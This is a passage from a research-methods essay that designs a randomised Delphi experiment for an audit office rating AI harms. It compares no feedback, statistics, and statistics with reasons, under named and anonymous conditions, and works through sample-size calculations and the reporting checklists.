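| 13–15 | Rate the same impacts again under one of six conditions | The second-round answers |
| 21–22 | Rate them a third time, in private and without feedback | The follow-up answers |

*The COMET Handbook* (Williamson, Altman and colleagues, 2017) covers Delphi studies that choose outcomes for medical trials, and much of its advice applies here. It notes that an open question at the start helps catch important omissions, while one at the end helps make a list complete. The audit office asks both, the second when it sends out the draft list. The handbook also recommends that researchers write the rule for accepting suggestions into the study protocol, such as requiring at least two people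 to make the same suggestion.

The office needs a short list, so it takes the four impacts that each kind of participant named most often. Otherwise an impact that only claimants know about would compete for a place with those that everyone has read about.

Thirty participants then explain to an interviewer how they understand each item in the draft. If one person in ten reads an item in an unexpected way, there is a 96% chance that at least one of the 30 will, about twice the chance with the MIT team's six testers. The office also keeps the items short. Schifano and Niederberger cite a recommended limit of 25 words and an experiment in which longer and more abstract statements drew more moderate ratings. Vague wording could therefore make a panel appear to agree before it has seen any feedback.

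In round one, everyone rates all 20 impacts and writes a one-sentence reason for each of five chosen at random. A computer shuffles the items for each person and keeps that order in later rounds. Williamson and colleagues describe a trial in which the order of the items seemed to affect the response rate and the ratings, so a new order in round two could produce changes that look like influence.

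Before sending any feedback, the office puts the first-round answers, without names, in a public archive along with its plan for analysing the results. Readers can then see what participants thought before the group could influence them.

### The six conditions

A computer randomly assigns participants to one of three kinds of feedback, separately within each group of participants, as Brookes and colleagues did with patients and professionals.

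One group answers again without feedback. A second sees a histogram and the median of all 750 first-round answers. A third sees the same statistics plus six written reasons for each impact, three from people who gave high ratings and three from people who gave low ones. The equal numbers matter because readers would also infer from a four-to-two split which side was larger. The office draws the reasons at random from the legible ones, so its preferences have little effect on what participants read.

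Participants all see their own earlier rating but, unlike the MIT panellists, have to enter the new one. Those who get statistics all see the same ones, because trials by Brookes and colleagues showed that it matters whose scores people see.

The computer also splits each group in half. Before round two, the office tells the anonymous half that nobody outside the research team will see who gave which answer. It tells the named half that it will send their new ratings, with their names, to everyone in their group once the round closes, and it does so. The feedback is unsigned in both halves. If only the named half saw signed reasons, its members might change their ratings because an expert wrote one of them, and the office could not separate that effect from the effect of having an audience.

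Naming half the participants creates an ethical and practical problem. Participants must agree when they sign up that they may be named, so an official who would lose her job over a candid answer will probably decline. The study will then tend to underestimate the pressure on people like her. Others may leave when they learn they will be named. The office can compare the first-round ratings of those who leave each condition, much as *Evaluation of interventions for informed consent for randomised controlled trials (ELICIT)* plans to do for two kinds of feedback.

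Williamson and colleagues recommend instructions that remind participants in every round that the aim is consensus on a core set of items. That suits a team that needs a short list, but here it would encourage the conformity that the study is trying to measure. The audit office instead tells participants that it wants each person's best judgment and that there will be three rounds whatever they answer, so nobody can end the study sooner by agreeing.

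### What each comparison isolates

The group without feedback shows how many people change their answers through second thoughts, carelessness or chance. Earlier experiments gave conflicting results on this. Comparing that group with the statistics group isolates the effect of seeing other people's ratings, and comparing the statistics group with the group that also read reasons isolates the effect of the reasons. The difference between the named and anonymous halves is the effect of having an audience.

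The next table shows the share of people who would revise a given answer if a single explanation accounted for all the influence. The figures are invented, and the first number in each pair is for the anonymous half.

| What moves people | No feedback (anonymous / named) | Statistics | Statistics and reasons | Six weeks later, in private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second thoughts only | 10% / 10% | 10% / 10% | 10% / 10% | No difference between groups |
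| Learning from reasons | 10% / 10% | 12% / 12% | 22% / 22% | Most revisions remain |
| Treating the median as evidence | 10% / 10% | 20% / 20% | 22% / 22% | Most revisions remain |
| Wishing to fit in | 10% / 12% | 14% / 26% | 14% / 26% | Many of the named half return to their first answer |

Only the split between named and anonymous answers distinguishes two of these explanations. Overall, 20% of the statistics group revise their answers whether participants treat the median as evidence or want to fit in. Treating the median as evidence is informational influence, even though the participants have read no reasons.

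The direction of the changes also helps separate learning from conformity. People who want to fit in should move towards the median, but people who learn from others' reasons should sometimes move away from it, when someone in the minority has made a good point. The office therefore counts the moves in each direction and subtracts those made in the group without feedback, because some answers will move towards the middle by chance.

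Real results will mix learning and conformity, and some will stay ambiguous. A person may dislike disagreeing with the group even when nobody can see it, so a revision in the anonymous half doesn't prove that someone learned anything. An audience can also make people think harder, so if the named half revises more but also becomes more accurate on questions with known answers, conformity is the less likely explanation.

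The office could measure how much the median itself influences people without faking a histogram, as the transport planning experiment did. It could show each person the median rating of 15 randomly chosen panellists. By chance, one participant would see a median of 5 and another a median of 7 for the same impact, both real. If people who started with the same rating then gave different ratings, the median they saw must have influenced them.

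The design has no group that sees reasons without statistics, so it can't show whether the statistics weaken the effect of the reasons. Adding one would take another 250 recruits.

### Checks on the revised answers

Suppose one impact is "people wrongly lose benefits because of an automated decision". Even with a definition, some participants may rate the total harm and others only the harm beyond what human caseworkers would cause. After round one and again after round two, the office asks everyone which of these they had in mind.

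In the group that reads reasons, suppose 120 people rate total harm, with a mean of 7.5, and 80 rate extra harm, with a mean of 4. After feedback, the means are 6.5 and 5.5. If the split is still 120 to 80, the ratings have converged even though people are still answering different questions. If 190 people now rate total harm, the reasons have clarified the wording, and the office should report a change in interpretation rather than a change of mind about AI. Asking people after round one which kind of harm they rated might itself make them reconsider, but all six conditions share that effect.

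Six short questions test accuracy. Three have published answers that few people know, such as the number of complaints about automated decisions the ombudsman recorded last year. The other three ask for figures that will come out within six months, such as the percentage of companies in the next official business survey that report using AI. The office can score the first three immediately and the rest when the figures appear.

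Questions whose answers can be checked are most useful when the first-round median turns out to be badly wrong. If a participant's first answer was closer to the truth than the median, and they then moved towards the median, they lost accuracy by following the group. Researchers can compare how often this happens among people who saw only statistics and people who also saw reasons.

Six questions are too few to rank the groups. Everyone in the statistics group sees the same median, so they tend to err in the same direction, and 200 people answering one question provide little more than one test of that median. Good scores also wouldn't prove that people judge five-year harms well.

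The follow-up checks whether the changes last. Six weeks after round two, everyone answers again in private, without feedback or a reminder of earlier ratings, and the office tells the named half that it won't circulate these answers. Suppose the average rating in the named statistics group moves 1.2 points towards the median in round two, while the named group without feedback moves 0.2. If those shifts are 0.4 and 0.2 at follow-up, four-fifths of the extra movement has gone, which suggests that people gave way in public without changing their minds. They might also have forgotten what they learned, but forgetting should affect the anonymous half just as much. News about AI during the six weeks should affect every group alike.

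A change that lasts is weaker evidence, because people can come to believe an answer that they first gave to fit in.

### How many people it takes

The office wants to detect a rise from 10% to 20% in the share of people who revise a given answer. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no difference, and wants an 80% chance (the study's power) of detecting a real one. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two shares and *p̄* is their average, each group needs

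*n* = [1.96 √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

people. With 10% and 20%, the two terms in the square brackets are 0.99 and 0.42. Their sum squared is 1.99, and dividing by 0.1² gives 199 people. Three groups need 597, and if a fifth of the recruits drop out, the office has to start with about 750. Williamson and colleagues consider a response of about 80% from each kind of participant satisfactory in most situations.

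The number changes a good deal with the assumptions.

| What the team wants to detect | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| A rise from 10% to 20% | 199 |
| A rise from 10% to 15% | 686 |
| A rise from 45% to 55% | 392 |
| A rise from 10% to 20%, with the 5% risk shared among three comparisons | 266 |
| A rise from 10% to 20% on average over 20 impacts, if one person's revisions have a correlation of 0.2 | 48 |

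A 10% baseline for changed answers is plausible for yes-or-no questions, since the clinicians in the schizophrenia studies changed 11% of theirs. On Brookes and colleagues' nine-point scales, people changed about half of their answers. The audit office also uses a nine-point scale, so it should count only changes of two points or more, or measure how far people move their answers.

Few real panels come close to these numbers. In the health studies reviewed by Schifano and Niederberger, the median panel had 31 people in the first round and 26 in the last. Splitting 26 people three ways leaves about nine in each group, so a rise from 10% to 20% would mean that two people revised an answer instead of one. The 214 people who finished the study by Saeri and colleagues would make groups of about 71, which would have a 38% chance of detecting the rise on a question that everyone answered. But panellists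 rated only the risks they knew, so the groups for most questions would have had between 11 and 54 people.

Brookes and colleagues had between 33 and 95 people in each feedback group, counting patients and professionals separately. They did no sample-size calculation because they added their trials to Delphi studies that were already planned, and they call their statistical tests largely exploratory. Williamson and colleagues describe panel size in general as a pragmatic choice, not based on statistical power.

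Comparing named and anonymous answers takes more people than the total suggests. The statistics group has about 100 named people and 100 anonymous ones, which gives only an even chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 20%. Combining the two feedback groups gives 200 of each, which is enough. Testing whether names matter more with feedback than without it would take nearly 400 people in each of the six conditions, or about 2,400 in all.

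Recruitment may be the hardest part. About a fifth of the experts the MIT team invited completed its survey, and at that rate the office would have to invite nearly 3,800 people to get 750 participants.

### Several ratings from one person

When one person rates 20 impacts, the office gets 20 chances to see a revision, but these are less informative than one rating from each of 20 people, because some people change their minds easily and others hardly ever do. The formula used earlier for extra copies of a language model applies here too. With 20 ratings and a correlation of 0.2 between any two revisions by the same person, each participant gives as much information as 4.2 people who rate one impact each, so the requirement falls from 199 people to 48. Adding more impacts could never raise the 4.2 above five, so lengthening the questionnaire soon stops helping and may drive people away.

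With 48 people per group, the office could learn whether feedback changes ratings on average over these 20 impacts, but it would still need 199 per group to learn whether feedback changes the rating of wrongful benefit refusals in particular.

Asking the same people before and after feedback can also reduce the number of people a study needs. Much of the difference between two people's ratings comes from how severe they think AI's harms are in general, and their first answers already show this. Brookes and colleagues adjusted second-round scores for first-round ones before comparing them. If the two scores have a correlation of 0.8, this adjustment removes 64% of the variation in second-round scores, so a comparison of average ratings needs only 36% as many people.

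All these calculations count each person as a separate observation, which works because everyone in a feedback group sees the same fixed summary of round one. Bolger and colleagues recommend a similar approach, in which one person answers, sees others' views and answers again, because experiments with real interacting groups are hard to organise and often lack statistical power. If the office fed each group's second-round answers back to it, members would influence one another's later answers, and the whole group would have to be counted as a single observation.

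### Compared with the reporting guidance

Two recent checklists specify what researchers should report about a Delphi study. *ACCORD (ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document)* (Gattrell, Logullo and colleagues, 2024) lists 35 items for any method of reaching consensus in health research. DELPHISTAR, presented in *Delphi studies in social and health sciences* (Niederberger, Schifano and colleagues, 2024), has 38 items and covers only Delphi studies. The COMET handbook instead advises researchers on how to run a study.

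| Part of the design | ACCORD | DELPHISTAR | COMET handbook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan fixed in advance | Report any registration and departures from the plan | Report the protocol and departures from the plan | Put the consensus rule in the protocol |
| Participants' own items | Report whether they could propose any | Report how the questionnaire came about | Let participants add items |
| Test of how people read the questions | Report any pilot, or say there was none | Item rejected (42% support) | Pilot the items with think-aloud interviews |
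| First-round answers | Report the final outcome | Report the results of every round | Compare scores between rounds |
| Anonymity | Report where it applied, to whom and how | Item rejected (49% support) | Presented as an advantage of the method |
| Group asked again without feedback | No item | No item | Mentions trials of different kinds of feedback |

A team could follow ACCORD fully and still publish only its last round, which would hide any effect of feedback on the ratings. DELPHISTAR would prevent this but leaves out anonymity, though one or two more votes would have kept the anonymity item for another round. Its panel also did not agree on whether researchers should report the availability of their data (61%) or how they handled dropouts (73%, just under the 75% threshold). An AI study would do best to combine the two checklists.

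DELPHISTAR was designed for the social sciences as well as health. Gattrell and colleagues limit ACCORD to health, though *ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document (ACCORD) explanation and elaboration* says it may also be useful in related fields such as education. *An introduction to Delphi studies and consensus methods for genetic counselors* points out that the checklists are so recent that nobody yet knows how widely researchers will adopt them.

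Neither checklist requires an experiment, and Gattrell and colleagues say theirs is not a guide to designing studies. But both teams chose their items through Delphi studies, whose results show why a single vote can mislead. In Gattrell and colleagues' ACCORD study, 87.5% of the panel at first wanted researchers to report the role of patients and the public. After feedback, support fell to 73.1% and then rose to 76.0%, below the 80% threshold. The study required agreement in two rounds, so the item failed, though the steering committee later restored it. Niederberger and colleagues accepted items after one successful vote, and under that rule it would have passed on the first vote.

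Panellists may have changed their votes because of other people's comments, because of the percentages, or because they reconsidered on their own. A group that voted twice without feedback could have shown how much of the fall came from reconsidering alone.

*Conducting Delphi surveys in medical education research* makes the common recommendation that researchers name the experts afterwards if they consent. The audit office can do this in its experiment, but it should tell all participants about the list before round one and publish it separately from the answers. Otherwise, participants in the anonymous half might behave as if they had an audience.

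### A version for thirty people

A team with 30 panellists has too few people to split into six groups, but it can randomise the impacts instead. In round two, each person re-rates all twenty impacts but sees feedback on only ten, which a computer picks at random, separately for each panellist. The team then compares each person's changes with and without feedback, so it doesn't matter that some people change their minds more readily than others.

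If feedback raised every person's rate of revision from 10% to 20%, about 20 people would be enough to detect the effect. People probably respond differently, and if the effect had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points between them, detecting it would take nearly 40. Thirty is therefore a reasonable size for a first attempt. The main risk is that feedback on one impact changes how a person rates another. Someone who learns that the panel is worried about fraud may also raise their rating for privacy, which would make the effect of feedback look smaller than it is.

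The split between named and anonymous answers is the easiest part to drop, since most Delphi studies keep answers anonymous. Without it, the team can't tell people who treat the median as evidence from people who want to fit in. The team can also give statistics and reasons together, but then it won't know which of them changed people's answers.

Dropping the follow-up saves about two months, but then the team can't tell whether any change in answers lasted beyond the study. The near-term questions take participants only a few minutes, and without them the team would have no evidence that people who changed their answers became more accurate.

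The team can replace the separate round for naming impacts with an open question at the start of round one. Any impact added this way will have no first-round ratings, so the team must leave it out of the comparison. The team can also replace the check on how people read the questions with a tick box for whether they rated total or extra harm, but this would catch only that one ambiguity.

Keeping and publishing the first-round answers takes almost no extra work, and every team should do it. With those answers, even a panel of 12 with no comparison group can show how far its ratings moved, which is more than the published results of the four AI panels show.
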